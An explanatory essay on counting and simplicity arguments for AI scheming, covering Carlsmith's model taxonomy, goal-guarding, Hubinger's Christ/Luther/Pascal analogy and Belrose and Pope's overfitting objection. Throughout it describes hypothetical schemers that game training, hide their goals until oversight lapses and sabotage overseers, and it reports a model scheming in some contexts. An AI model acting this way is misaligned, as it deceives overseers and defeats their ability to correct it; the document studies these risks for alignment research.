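# Counting and simplicity arguments for scheming: where the training objective ends and inductive bias begins

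## Background: objectives, inductive bias and scheming

In the literature on AI alignment, a schemer is an AI system that performs well in training because it expects good performance to bring power later, to itself or to other AI systems. Deceptive alignment is an older name for much the same thing. The worry is that ordinary training could produce a schemer without anyone intending it. One common argument for expecting this is that many more goals would lead a model to scheme than would lead it to earn its score honestly. Another is that a schemer's goal can be simpler. Both arguments concern cases where several kinds of model would do equally well in training, so the score can't determine which kind training produces. Machine-learning researchers call whatever does determine it inductive bias.

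### Training on a loss

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. To train one, the designers write down a loss, a formula that turns the network's output on a training example into a number, where lower is better. For a model that learns to predict text, the usual loss at each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then repeats one small step a great many times. It takes a batch of examples $B$, computes how the average loss on the batch would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

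$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L_B(w_t)$$

where $w_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps and $\eta$ is the size of the step. In reinforcement learning the signal is a reward. The model acts, some process scores what it did, and the update makes high-scoring actions more probable. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long analysis of the arguments for and against expecting schemers, mostly has in mind a combination of the two: a first phase of text prediction, then reinforcement learning in which human judgments supply the reward. Whatever loss or reward the designers wrote down is the stated objective.

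The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on the training examples, so different weights can have the same loss. For example, if a toy network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, computes $y = abx$ and the training data all lie on the line $y = 6x$, then $(2, 3)$, $(1, 6)$, $(-3, -2)$ and every other pair whose product is 6 give zero loss. Each pair is a different parameterization, or setting of the weights, but they all compute the same function, so the network's outputs don't depend on which pair SGD finds.

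The choice between two settings matters more when they agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. The line $y = x$ and the parabola $y = x^2$ both pass through $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but at $x = 10$ the line gives 10 and the parabola gives 100.

In practice, large networks can fit the same training data and behave very differently on new data. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a classifier for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, about what guessing would give. SGD without the extra term fitted the training set perfectly, and its network scored 98.5% on new data. The bad networks were close to the good one in weight space. So the training data did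 not rule out the bad networks, but SGD without the extra term still found the good one.

### Inductive bias and priors

Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of inductive bias in 1980. As *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes it, bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Mitchell also argued that a learner with no bias can do no better than memorize those examples.

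Suppose a learner must find a yes-or-no rule over three binary features. There are eight possible inputs and 256 possible rules. After the learner has seen the answers for five inputs, eight rules still fit, and on each of the three unseen inputs four of those rules give yes and four give no. A learner that treats the eight rules alike has no basis for predicting the unseen answers. To predict, it must favour some of the rules, and the data don't determine which.

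The Bayesian version of the idea is the prior, the probability that a hypothesis has before any data come in. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) equates the two: from a Bayesian standpoint, inductive biases are the assumptions about the desired function that precede all observation. Bayes' rule shows what such assumptions do when two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ face the same data $D$:

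$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

If both fit the data equally well, the first ratio on the right equals 1, so the odds after training equal the odds before it.

A simplicity prior favours simpler hypotheses. It usually gives a hypothesis $h$ a probability proportional to $2^{-K(h)}$, where $K(h)$ is the description length, the number of bits needed to write $h$ down in some chosen language. A hypothesis ten bits shorter than its rival therefore starts out $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as probable. The choice of language affects these lengths, so it can change the odds a great deal.

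SGD does not apply Bayes' rule, so a neural network's "prior" loosely means how strongly training favors some solutions over others. This preference need not be absolute. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) uses "soft inductive bias" for a preference among solutions that fit equally well, where the network can still represent all of them. Whether a bias helps depends on how well it matches the world. SGD's bias works very well for distinguishing images, and much of the dispute about scheming is over whether it works as well for distinguishing motives.

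### Four models and a gold coin

Carlsmith's taxonomy applies these ideas to models that have goals. He assumes that the models make plans in pursuit of objectives, and he admits that this assumption is not innocuous. He defines an episode as the stretch of time whose outcomes training pushes the model to care about. Training does not penalize a model for ignoring everything that happens after the episode. An episode in this sense can be longer than what engineers label an episode, and determining its length requires looking closely at how the updates work.

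Suppose the designers reward a model for getting gold coins on the episode, and coins are the only gold objects in the training environment. Getting gold coins is the specified goal, meaning the goal that the training process rewards. At least four quite different models could score well.

- A *training saint* wants gold coins on the episode, for their own sake.
- A *misgeneralized non-training-gamer* wants gold things in general. In this environment that comes to the same behaviour.
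- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* understands how the training process scores it and wants the score. It collects coins because coins are what the process counts.
- A *schemer* also understands the scoring and also aims at it, but only as a means. What it wants lies beyond the episode (as many paperclips as possible over the coming century, say), and it collects coins because a high score now seems likely to leave it, or other AIs, with more power later.

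Carlsmith calls what the last two do training-gaming, which means aiming at reward on the episode while understanding the training process. He compares the training saint to an engineer who tries to build good widgets, and the training-gamers to engineers who work for a good performance review, either because they like good reviews or because they want something a good review will bring.

The models behave differently once the situation changes. In one of Carlsmith's tests, gold cupcakes are easier to reach than gold coins, but the reward process still counts coins. In another, which he calls an honest test, the model gets credible evidence that tampering or other bad behaviour will earn it reward. The entries below that he does not state explicitly follow from his definitions.

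| Model | Cupcakes in easier reach than coins | A real chance to inflate its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Goes for the coins | No interest in it |
| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | Goes for the cupcakes and scores lower | No interest in it |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Goes for the coins | Takes it |
| Schemer | Goes for the coins while it expects oversight | May refuse, to keep its cover |

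If designers put cupcakes into training, the second model loses reward and SGD changes it. The set of models that score equally well therefore shrinks as the training data become more varied. More variety of this kind does much less against the two training-gamers, since a model that knows what the process rewards can produce that behavior in each new situation.

All four types are idealizations. Carlsmith expects that a real model's motives could mix several of them. He also doubts that one can always identify a single specified goal, because the answer depends on where one thinks the reward process begins. A training saint can also be dangerous if the reward is misspecified.

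This last case is a failure of *outer alignment*, in which the specified goal is not what the designers wanted, as when the reward counts stolen coins along with honestly obtained ones. In a failure of *inner alignment*, the specified goal is fine but the model ends up with a different one, as with the model that loves gold things. A schemer is usually an inner alignment failure, but most inner alignment failures are not schemers, because a model can want the wrong thing without understanding the training process or planning to exploit it.

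### What a schemer needs

Carlsmith breaks scheming down into three requirements.

The first is *situational awareness*. The model has to know that it is a model in training, and roughly what the training rewards. Carlsmith expects advanced systems that work on real tasks with internet access to acquire this by default, because it is useful for the tasks and the information is readily available to them.

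The second is a *beyond-episode goal*, a goal about outcomes later than those that affect the model's training reward. Carlsmith sees two ways a model could acquire one. The goal could arise on its own, perhaps because goals have no time limits by default. Or SGD could produce it because a model with such a goal would start gaming its training and so score better. A serious objection to the second route is that SGD moves in tiny steps, each of which has to improve the reward, and a goal that reaches only slightly further into the future may not improve it. Both routes also face the problem that training penalizes any long-term goal that leads a model to give up reward now, at least until the model understands its situation well enough to stop giving up reward.

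The third requirement is that the model *pursues reward as part of a strategy for gaining power*. The best-known reason it might do so is to protect its goal from change. Carlsmith borrows an example from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in which training rewards a robot for going to place A, but the robot wants to go to place B. The designers may adjust the robot after each of two training episodes, and it is then deployed for three episodes with no more adjustments. If it goes to B in the first episode, training corrects it and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it can go to B in all three deployment episodes.

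The robot's reasoning holds only if good behaviour in training keeps its goal intact, and Carlsmith is unsure that it would. SGD keeps adjusting a model that already scores well, and those adjustments may well alter the goal if it is a tangle of habits rather than a separate component. The model must also expect that its goal will later gain enough power to justify the wait.

### How likely people think it is

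Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model will perform well in training in substantial part as a way to get power. The estimate assumes that the model is coherently goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human level, and that it was trained with a fairly standard recipe of pre-training and human feedback over varied, long tasks. He describes the number as a gut estimate and puts more weight on the analysis.

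Belrose and Pope put the probability of schemers emerging spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less", lower by a factor of 250. Another sceptical estimate, less than 1% for the first transformative AI systems, is based on the order in which a model acquires knowledge and goals. On this account, a model learns in pre-training what people are likely to want from it, long before it could acquire goals that extend beyond the episode, and later training can then attach its goals directly to that understanding.

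These figures do not all measure the same thing. Carlsmith assumes goal-directedness and situational awareness from the start, while Belrose and Pope doubt that networks will contain the kind of separable goal his argument relies on. This explains some of the gap, but most of it comes from how each side views inductive bias. Carlsmith finds schemer-like goals "scarily common in goal-space" and gives that real weight, although he thinks the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning could outweigh it. Belrose and Pope argue that the number of such goals is no evidence about what SGD will find, and that the known biases of neural networks are evidence against scheming.

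The evidence from actual systems is mixed. In 2023 Carlsmith knew of no AI that had started scheming without researchers setting it up. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) cites Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as a model that schemes for animal welfare or harmlessness in certain contexts and rarely otherwise. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) finds that current misalignment, though still somewhat incoherent, looks increasingly like a drive to do well in training and evaluation. That drive is closer to reward-on-the-episode seeking than to scheming.

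### What breaks the tie

Mallen and Shlegeris also give the most recent general statement of the underlying problem. They call a motivation fit to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. In their simplified picture of reinforcement learning, three families of motivation tie for maximum fitness: reward-seekers, schemers, and kludges, which are bundles of narrower drives that together happen to earn full reward. In practice the tie is not exact, because a schemer loses fitness if it holds back on some tasks or mistakes a trap for a real opportunity. Mallen and Shlegeris also do not expect training to bring any model to maximum fitness. But fitness alone does not determine which of these motivations a model ends up with. This matters because, as Mallen points out in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), models that behave almost identically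 in training can behave radically differently in deployment.

To break the tie between motivations, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "implicit priors", its term for anything other than behaviour that favours one motivation over another. These include simplicity, the large number of schemer-like goals, and the speed of a model's reasoning. It is not obvious that all three are priors. One commenter objected that slow reasoning can count against a model only by lowering its reward, which would make speed part of what the reward selects for rather than a prior.

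Simplicity makes it even harder to separate the training objective from inductive bias. Designers can add a penalty on complexity to the loss, which makes a preference for simple models part of the stated objective. Wilson gives this as one of the ordinary ways to create a soft bias. But *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that SGD and its variants lean towards simple functions even without such a penalty. It lists the architecture, training data, loss function and optimization method among the factors that determine a network's inductive bias. Designers choose all four, though they may have no view about which goals those choices will favour.

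If a training saint and a schemer get the same reward but a simplicity prior favors one of them, we can ask whether the designers specified that prior or training added it. Either way, the simplicity preference is part of the full selection criterion, meaning everything that determines which model comes out of training.

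## The counting argument: from many possible goals to a likely schemer

The counting argument tries to predict which kind of model training will produce while assuming very little about inductive bias. It compares how many models of each kind would do well in training. Carlsmith sets it out in four steps. Applied to the gold coins, they run:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. A training saint has to value gold coins on the episode. A misgeneralized non-training-gamer has to value something that goes along with those coins very closely, because it isn't aiming at the score. A reward-on-the-episode seeker has to value the reward itself.
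2. A schemer can have a very wide range of beyond-episode goals. It could want paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness.
3. In this sense there are "more" schemers that perform well in training than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

Carlsmith's name for this is the strict counting argument, because it goes straight from "there are more schemers" to "SGD probably selects one".

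A schemer can have almost any goal because its goal doesn't affect what it does in training. A model that wants paperclips and a model that wants staples both conclude that they should score well now, so both collect coins. A non-schemer's goal does affect what it does, as with the model that goes after gold cupcakes.

More varied training data rule out more misgeneralized models but not schemers that already understand the training process, so schemers make up an even larger share of the models that remain.

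In a related argument that Carlsmith reports, Mark Xu says that a powerful model will pursue many things, most of them only as means to something else. This suggests that most of the models that pursue any given thing, such as gold coins, do so as a means.

### Narrow targets and car parts

The counting argument is a special case of a general worry about misalignment, that only a few of the many possible goals are good. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a popular version. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, since any of these likings could lead it to paint the barn.

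Carlsmith thinks the general worry is reached too quickly. He borrows a comparison from Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but it would be silly to conclude that cars are very difficult to build. Training doesn't pick goals at random, just as people who build cars don't arrange the parts at random. The counting argument for scheming partly accounts for this. On this argument, training will narrow the field to models that get high reward, but schemers will still outnumber the other models that remain.

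### Which goals lead to scheming

According to Carlsmith, schemers can have almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good strategy for pursuing such goals, whether because good behaviour in training protects a model's goal from change or for some other reason.

The number of goals that could lead to scheming depends on whether goal-guarding works. If it doesn't, a model might still scheme because it values its own survival, or because it values power for AIs in general, whatever those AIs want. But these goals are much more specific than "anything long-term", and Carlsmith admits that relying on them weakens the contrast between schemers and other models. If only models that value AI power for its own sake had a reason to scheme, schemers would also need a fairly specific goal, and it would no longer be obvious that they outnumber non-schemers.

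The wider idea behind the condition is instrumental convergence. In Nick Bostrom's version, some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Power is the usual example. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the use of this idea in arguments for AI risk. It separates the claim that power would help an agent realize its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue power, and notes that many writers assume or argue that the first implies the second. This distinction matters for the counting argument because power may serve nearly every long-term goal, but only the models that work this out and game their training because of it are schemers.

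### The premise of a tie

Even if a great many goals would lead to scheming, and most high-scoring models are schemers, it doesn't follow that training will probably produce a schemer.

According to Carlsmith, the premise that would fill the gap is that every individual model in the count gets the same reward and does equally well on whatever else SGD's inductive biases favour. SGD would then be equally likely to select any of them, and schemers would get most of the probability because there are more of them.

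One line of algebra shows what the premise does. Let $N_S$ be the number of high-scoring schemers and $N_N$ the number of high-scoring non-schemers. Let $\bar w_S$ and $\bar w_N$ be the average weight that training gives to a single model of each kind, so that a model with twice the weight is twice as likely to come out. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})} = \frac{N_S}{N_N} \times \frac{\bar w_S}{\bar w_N}$$

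The strict argument relies on an estimate of the ratio of schemers to non-schemers and assumes that training gives the average member of each group equal weight. With 1,000 schemers and 10 non-schemers, a schemer is then 100 times as likely. But if training favours the average non-schemer by a factor of 200, a non-schemer is twice as likely.

Carlsmith doubts that the weights are equal, since the classes differ in ways that might matter to SGD. The clearest difference is that a schemer has to do extra reasoning. It must work out that scoring well now serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape. To estimate the scale roughly, Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform just under 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If a schemer spends ten of those steps deciding to game its training, it loses about 0.1% of the computation it could have used to score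 well.

A schemer that also works against its overseers during training has extra work to do. Carlsmith compares it to a spy in the Manhattan Project, who can act just like a loyal employee if he only has to seem loyal, but has a harder job if he also sabotages the project. A patient schemer can avoid most of this extra work by behaving well until a real opportunity comes, which leaves it nearly even with a non-schemer.

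How much a 0.1% handicap matters depends on how hard training optimizes. Carlsmith thinks a difference this small could easily be outweighed by other factors, such as how early the designers stop training. The tie could then roughly hold, but that would depend on the particular training run, and listing possible goals can't establish it.

### Ignorance and restaurants

We could also assign equal chances out of ignorance. SGD may favour some individual models, but we don't know which, so we give each one the same chance of being favoured.

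Carlsmith answers with an analogy. You want to predict which restaurant Bob went to, but you don't know whether he prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food. There might be ten Chinese restaurants nearby for every Mexican one. If you spread your probability evenly over restaurants, a Chinese restaurant is ten times as likely as a Mexican one. But if Bob simply likes Mexican food better, the larger number of Chinese restaurants doesn't help predict where he ate. Since you don't know his taste in cuisine, it is tempting to spread your probability more evenly over cuisines, and then the number of restaurants hardly matters.

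Carlsmith says the number of restaurants isn't quite irrelevant, because more restaurants means more variation in quality. If Bob just wants the best meal, whatever the cuisine, and quality varies at random, then ten-to-one odds are exactly right. So the count is a good guide if the properties SGD selects for vary from model to model regardless of class, but a poor one if the classes themselves differ in those properties, as Carlsmith suspects they do.

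Spreading probability evenly over classes also has a problem, because the result depends on how we define the classes. A schemer gets a probability of one in four with Carlsmith's four types, but one in two if we group the three non-schemer types together.

### How much selection it takes

Even a very lopsided count might be easy to overcome. In Carlsmith's toy example, which uses a ratio he made up, there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If SGD chose among them at random, a schemer would be about $10^{30}$ times as likely as a non-schemer. But if each step of gradient descent can cut the space of goals at least in half, 100 steps can cancel that ratio. Selection for a non-schemer could then overcome the count if the advantage of getting one were worth 100 extra steps of training. Carlsmith understands from an informal conversation with a friend that training a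 model with over a trillion parameters may well take more than a million steps.

The example shows that relatively few selection steps can reverse a huge ratio between two counts, because their effects multiply. It doesn't show that SGD will reverse it. A step that halves both schemers and non-schemers leaves the ratio unchanged. The 100 halvings have to apply to schemers alone, and that happens only if non-schemers do better by some standard that affects what SGD selects. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that they do, because schemers have to do extra reasoning, and calls this a key source of hope. If the two classes tie on every such standard, the ratio stays at $2^{100}$.

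### The hazy version

Partly because of these doubts, Carlsmith relies instead on a looser argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, assuming that scheming is a good strategy. So unless there is a strong reason to think training won't select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantive weight.

Here Carlsmith uses the count to distinguish scheming from other odd possibilities, and no longer to fix a probability. A model could in principle game its training because it wants the staff of the lab that developed it to get raises. Carlsmith can't rule that out either, but he wouldn't give it significant weight, since it requires a very particular goal.

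He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" and would like to separate it into parts that can be analysed one at a time. He also wonders whether it moves him for a bad reason, since he has spent a lot of time around discussions that take scheming seriously and his brain may be deferring to them. Elsewhere in his report, he describes the hazy argument as mainly a move towards agnosticism about what SGD prefers.

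Still, he thinks some kind of counting underlies most of the case for scheming. For example, the idea that goals have no time limits by default amounts to the claim that beyond-episode goals greatly outnumber the others. Another argument concerns a model that has just become situationally aware and doesn't yet score as well as it could. On this argument, schemer-like goals are so common that one of them will probably be close to the model's current goal, and SGD can move the model there more easily than anywhere else.

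In the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reply that the hazy and strict versions have similar structures. They say both assume a roughly uniform prior over the goals training might produce, and the strict version is at least precise about it. Their main objection is that the same kind of count would predict that neural networks always overfit.

Critics are right that "lots of ways" is not evidence for scheming unless the ways have broadly comparable chances. But the hazy argument can work even if those chances are far from equal. If schemers outnumbered non-schemers by $2^{100}$ to 1, training could favour the average non-schemer by the same factor and the odds would still be even. Someone who has no idea how strongly SGD favours one class over the other can therefore have reason to treat scheming as a real possibility, but can't assign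 it a probability.

### Christ, Luther and Pascal

Evan Hubinger made a version of the counting argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk. He used an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which the Christian God wants humans who follow the Bible, and three very different people would all follow it well.

- **Jesus Christ** follows the Bible because he wants exactly what God wants. He stands for a model that has the intended goal built in. Hubinger's term is *internally aligned*, and such a model is close to a training saint.
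- **Martin Luther** follows the Bible because he cares about doing what it says, and he studies it to find out. He stands for a *corrigibly aligned* model, whose goal is a kind of pointer: work out what the designers want, then do that.
- **Blaise Pascal** follows the Bible because he thinks he may go to hell if he doesn't. He would rather be doing something else, perhaps mathematics. He stands for a *deceptively aligned* model, or schemer.

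Hubinger then asks how many there are of each. He finds essentially one Christ, since there is only one way to have exactly God's structure. There are more Luthers, because a Luther can point to the Bible in different ways, for example by reading different copies with the same text. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything, as long as he cares about it long-term and believes he will be worse off if he disobeys.

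Unlike Carlsmith's count, this one has no separate class for models that simply want reward. When someone at the talk asked whether a model might aim at the reward signal, Hubinger said he thought it pretty unlikely that a model would literally care about it, partly because the signal is usually complex to specify in terms of the model's environment.

That there is only one Christ also depends on what we count. Many settings of a large network's weights can compute the same function, as in the toy network $y = abx$, so there are many Christs if we count weight settings rather than goals. The number of Pascals rises too, though not necessarily by the same factor.

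Hubinger makes the count as a first pass at simplicity, which he explains as how many bits it takes to find the thing you want in the space of models. Since there are more Pascals, he says, you will probably have to fix fewer bits to specify one. This works because each bit of information halves the space that remains. If every model is equally likely, a class that fills a fraction $f$ of the space takes

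$$\log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

bits to locate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the space holds $2^{20}$ models, of which one is a Christ, 32 are Luthers and 32,768 are Pascals. It then takes 20 bits to locate the Christ, 15 to locate the Luthers and 5 to locate the Pascals. The 15-bit gap between Christ and the Pascals is the same fact as the ratio of 32,768 to 1.

Hubinger also uses bits to measure how much more selection the designers would have to add before training led to a good model. He calls this being some number of bits "underwater". If they are 10 bits underwater, a modest change such as ensembling (combining several models) might be enough, but at 10,000 bits they may have to rebuild the training process. He thinks it is unclear where they stand, though he guesses that they are underwater to some degree.

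Carlsmith warns against calling this kind of count simplicity. In that usage, a *set* of goals is simple if it is easy to land somewhere inside it, but the particular goals in the set need not be simple. When "schemer-like goals are simple" means only that the set is large, it restates the counting argument. Hubinger then makes a different claim, comparing the simplest single goal in each class by how many bits it takes to write down.

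### Counting goals that never run out

Counting works well on a finite list, but there are infinitely many possible goals. A schemer could want paperclips for a hundred years, or for a hundred and one, and so on. There are also infinitely many non-schemer goals. A model could want gold coins during the episode with a slight extra preference for shiny ones, and that preference could have any strength too small to change the model's behavior.

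With two endless lists, "more" has no fixed meaning. If you go through the whole numbers in the usual order, one in ten is a multiple of ten. If you instead alternate between multiples of ten and other numbers, half of your list consists of multiples of ten, and you never run out of either kind. The items on an endless list also can't all have the same probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Any positive probability would give a total above 1, and a probability of zero would give a total of zero.

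The argument needs a *measure*, a rule that assigns a size or probability to each part of the space. Carlsmith agrees, and says in a footnote that he uses "count" as a loose stand-in for one. He adds that a real computer can hold only finitely many settings of a network's weights, so a literal count would be possible there. But that count would give more weight to goals that more settings produce, and we can't learn which goals those are by listing examples such as paperclips, staples and happiness.

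*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows what it takes to make such a claim precise, in this case the claim that *most* final goals make it rational to pursue power. It represents a final goal as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and represents ignorance about what the agent wants as a probability distribution over all such functions. The distribution must give some probability to every region of the space that has non-zero volume. A "random agent" draws a utility function from this distribution, makes the choices that maximize its expected utility, and picks at random when options tie. A convergent instrumental goal is, roughly, something that a random agent is likely to choose.

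Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to one outcome, or right, where it can choose among three others. If each outcome's value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes right three times out of four. That result depends on the distribution. If another distribution still allowed every combination of values but usually gave the left-hand outcome a high value, most agents would go left.

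A random utility function is also a strange model of what training produces. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's post doubted that uniform sampling from the space of such functions makes sense without further constraints. The commenter also doubted that any serious argument for scheming had relied on it, since people who make these arguments usually talk about bits and complexity.

Hubinger offered a different measure in the same discussion. A computer reads its program from a tape, and each new bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A particular program of length $\ell$ then has probability $2^{-\ell}$, as under a simplicity prior. A critic said this makes a substantive assumption about which programs are more likely. Hubinger replied that it starts from indifference, and that the advantage of short programs follows from the mathematics. Both descriptions fit, because giving each bit value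 equal probability makes shorter programs more likely. Hubinger said he brought up the tape to show a flaw in the post's reasoning, and that it isn't his real reason for expecting deceptive alignment.

How much depends on the measure is easy to see with one non-schemer goal and 1,000 schemer goals:

| Rule for assigning probability | Odds of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Every goal gets the same | 1,000 to 1 |
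| Each class gets the same | 1 to 1 |
| $2^{-\ell}$, each schemer goal 10 bits shorter | 1,024,000 to 1 |
| $2^{-\ell}$, each schemer goal 10 bits longer | 1,000 to 1,024 |

The number of goals is the same in every row. A defender of the counting argument could claim that every reasonable measure favors schemers, but they would need an argument about how networks encode goals, and the list of goals doesn't provide one.

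### Where the objective has to stop

Every version of the argument relies on counting models that do equally well by some standard, so the choice of standard matters. If it is too loose, the argument repeats the mistake about car parts. Most settings of a network's weights produce gibberish, but training removes those, and nobody worries that a finished model will be one of them. The standard has to include at least the reward.

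The training objective also can't be defined so broadly that it settles the model's motives. In Mallen and Shlegeris's account, reward leaves the choice between motives open. Hubinger likewise assumes that all three of his classes perform perfectly in training, even after the designers have searched hard for examples they would fail on, and he leaves the choice between them to inductive bias.

The strict argument requires more than equal reward for schemers and non-schemers. SGD's inductive biases must also not favour either class, so that the two tie on the full selection criterion and chance decides the outcome. A single preference for either class breaks the tie. Suppose the designers add a small penalty to the loss for each step of reasoning. A schemer uses some steps to work out why it should collect coins, while a training saint just collects them, so the schemer now has the higher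 loss. If SGD already favoured models that reason less, the schemer would be at the same kind of disadvantage, even though the designers had not specified that preference.

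## The overfitting objection to counting, and the replies

A network overfits when it fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that if counting could predict what training produces, it would also predict that neural networks always overfit. Their parody follows Carlsmith's four steps:

1. To do well on new data, a network has to compute a fairly specific function.
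2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen.
3. In this sense there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalize.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a network that overfits.

Before deep learning, researchers commonly believed something similar, that a model with more parameters than data points would overfit. A popular textbook from 2006 illustrated this with polynomials. Infinitely many polynomials of high enough degree pass exactly through any ten points, and almost all of them are terrible at predicting an eleventh. But neural networks usually do generalize, so the parody must be flawed. Belrose and Pope think the argument for scheming has the same flaw.

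### Four-digit addition

Their worked example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number runs from 0 to 9,999, so there are $10{,}000^2 = 10^8$ possible pairs. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. A function gives one answer to every pair, so the number of possible functions is

$$19{,}999^{10^8} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

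The network saw 992 pairs in training. That fixes 992 answers and leaves the other 99,999,008 free, so the number of functions with a perfect training score is

$$19{,}999^{10^8 - 992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

If we pick one of these functions at random, it gets each unseen sum right with probability 1 in 19,999, so it will answer about 5,000 of the remaining hundred million correctly. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share of functions that get more than half right, but the number was too small for their software. We can find a rough bound by hand. With $n$ unseen sums there are at most $2^n$ ways to choose which ones come out right, and any particular half of them all come out right with probability $19{,}999^{-n/2}$. Multiplying the two shows that the share is less than 1 in $10^{184{,}000{,}000}$. The network that Caballero and colleagues trained nevertheless generalized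 to problems it hadn't seen.

A larger network can compute more functions, and most of the extra ones do badly on new data, so by this reasoning larger networks should generalize worse. In practice, wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, at least when engineers adjust the initial weights and learning rate to suit the width.

Goldstein and colleagues trained "poisoned" networks to fit the training set and fail on new data. This rules out the possible reply that networks can't represent the bad functions.

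Commenters found weaknesses in Belrose and Pope's further claim that networks "almost always" learn real patterns. One pointed out that Belrose and Pope cite a study by Miller and colleagues for a link between training and test performance, but the study seems to plot scores on one test set against scores on another. Another mentioned a version of GPT-3 that learned to multiply small numbers but failed on larger ones. But even patchy generalization is far better than a random draw from the functions would give.

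### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which says that we should give every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some of them. The principle's success with coins and dice is little evidence that it works elsewhere, because people build dice to land on each side a sixth of the time, and if ordinary coins were unfair we would use some other object to make random decisions.

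The principle of indifference also gives different answers when we describe the outcomes differently. A falling die can take any orientation, and if we treated all orientations as equally likely, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners fairly often. If we instead said only that an event happens or doesn't, we would give every event a probability of one half.

One of the standard paradoxes they mention is Bas van Fraassen's cube factory. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less. If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with half-metre sides has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre, so if every volume up to one cubic metre is equally likely, the answer is 1/8. The cubes are the same in both cases, and we can't choose between the answers just by treating all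 the possibilities alike.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle is false, and that neither counting argument can get started without it.

Carlsmith answered that they haven't explained how to reason without it. In his comment on the post, he imagines a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer, and asks how likely it is that the murderer is Mortimer P. Snodgrass. Nobody designed the town to pick murderers fairly, but it's still tempting to say something near 1 in 1,000. Another commenter gave a more everyday example. If you wonder whom you will meet first at school, you can correctly predict that it probably won't be any particular person.

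Carlsmith is right that we need some reasoning of this kind. But his example works partly because people are easy to count, and because we have no reason to think that being called Snodgrass is linked to murder. There is no obvious way to count goals, and whether a goal leads to scheming may well be linked to how easily SGD finds it.

### A goal inside the model

The philosopher Michael Huemer would restrict the principle of indifference so that, when one variable explains another, we apply it to the one that does the explaining. Belrose and Pope don't accept this view, but they see that it could save the counting argument for scheming. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, we can spread our probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. This would block the counting argument for overfitting without blocking the one for scheming.

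They therefore attack what they call goal realism, the idea that goals are explanatorily fundamental. This idea goes with a picture, described in Carlsmith's report, of a model with a "goal slot" that is separate from the machinery that pursues whatever is in the slot. On their own view, goal reductionism, a model learns many habits that are triggered by particular situations, and it may or may not be useful to sum these up as a goal.

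They argue in part that a goal slot is inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that a system able to take on any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal and give up shortcuts that would work only for that goal. Networks trained as a whole for their task with SGD usually perform better than networks that engineers assemble from reusable parts.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit internal objective might not explain much. Suppose a hospital's planning system asks a language model for $N$ possible plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the lowest-scoring plan. They expect a very large $N$ to produce plans that exploit errors in the scoring, such as telling staff to clean the surgical room constantly and never operate, rather than cunning plots to avoid lawsuits.

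Belrose and Pope's last argument is a reply to Jerry Fodor, who attacked the theory of natural selection by arguing that nature can't select frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at little black dots if the dots are usually flies. They say there is no precise fact about which of the two a frog is aiming at. In their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and SGD likewise only has to produce models that do.

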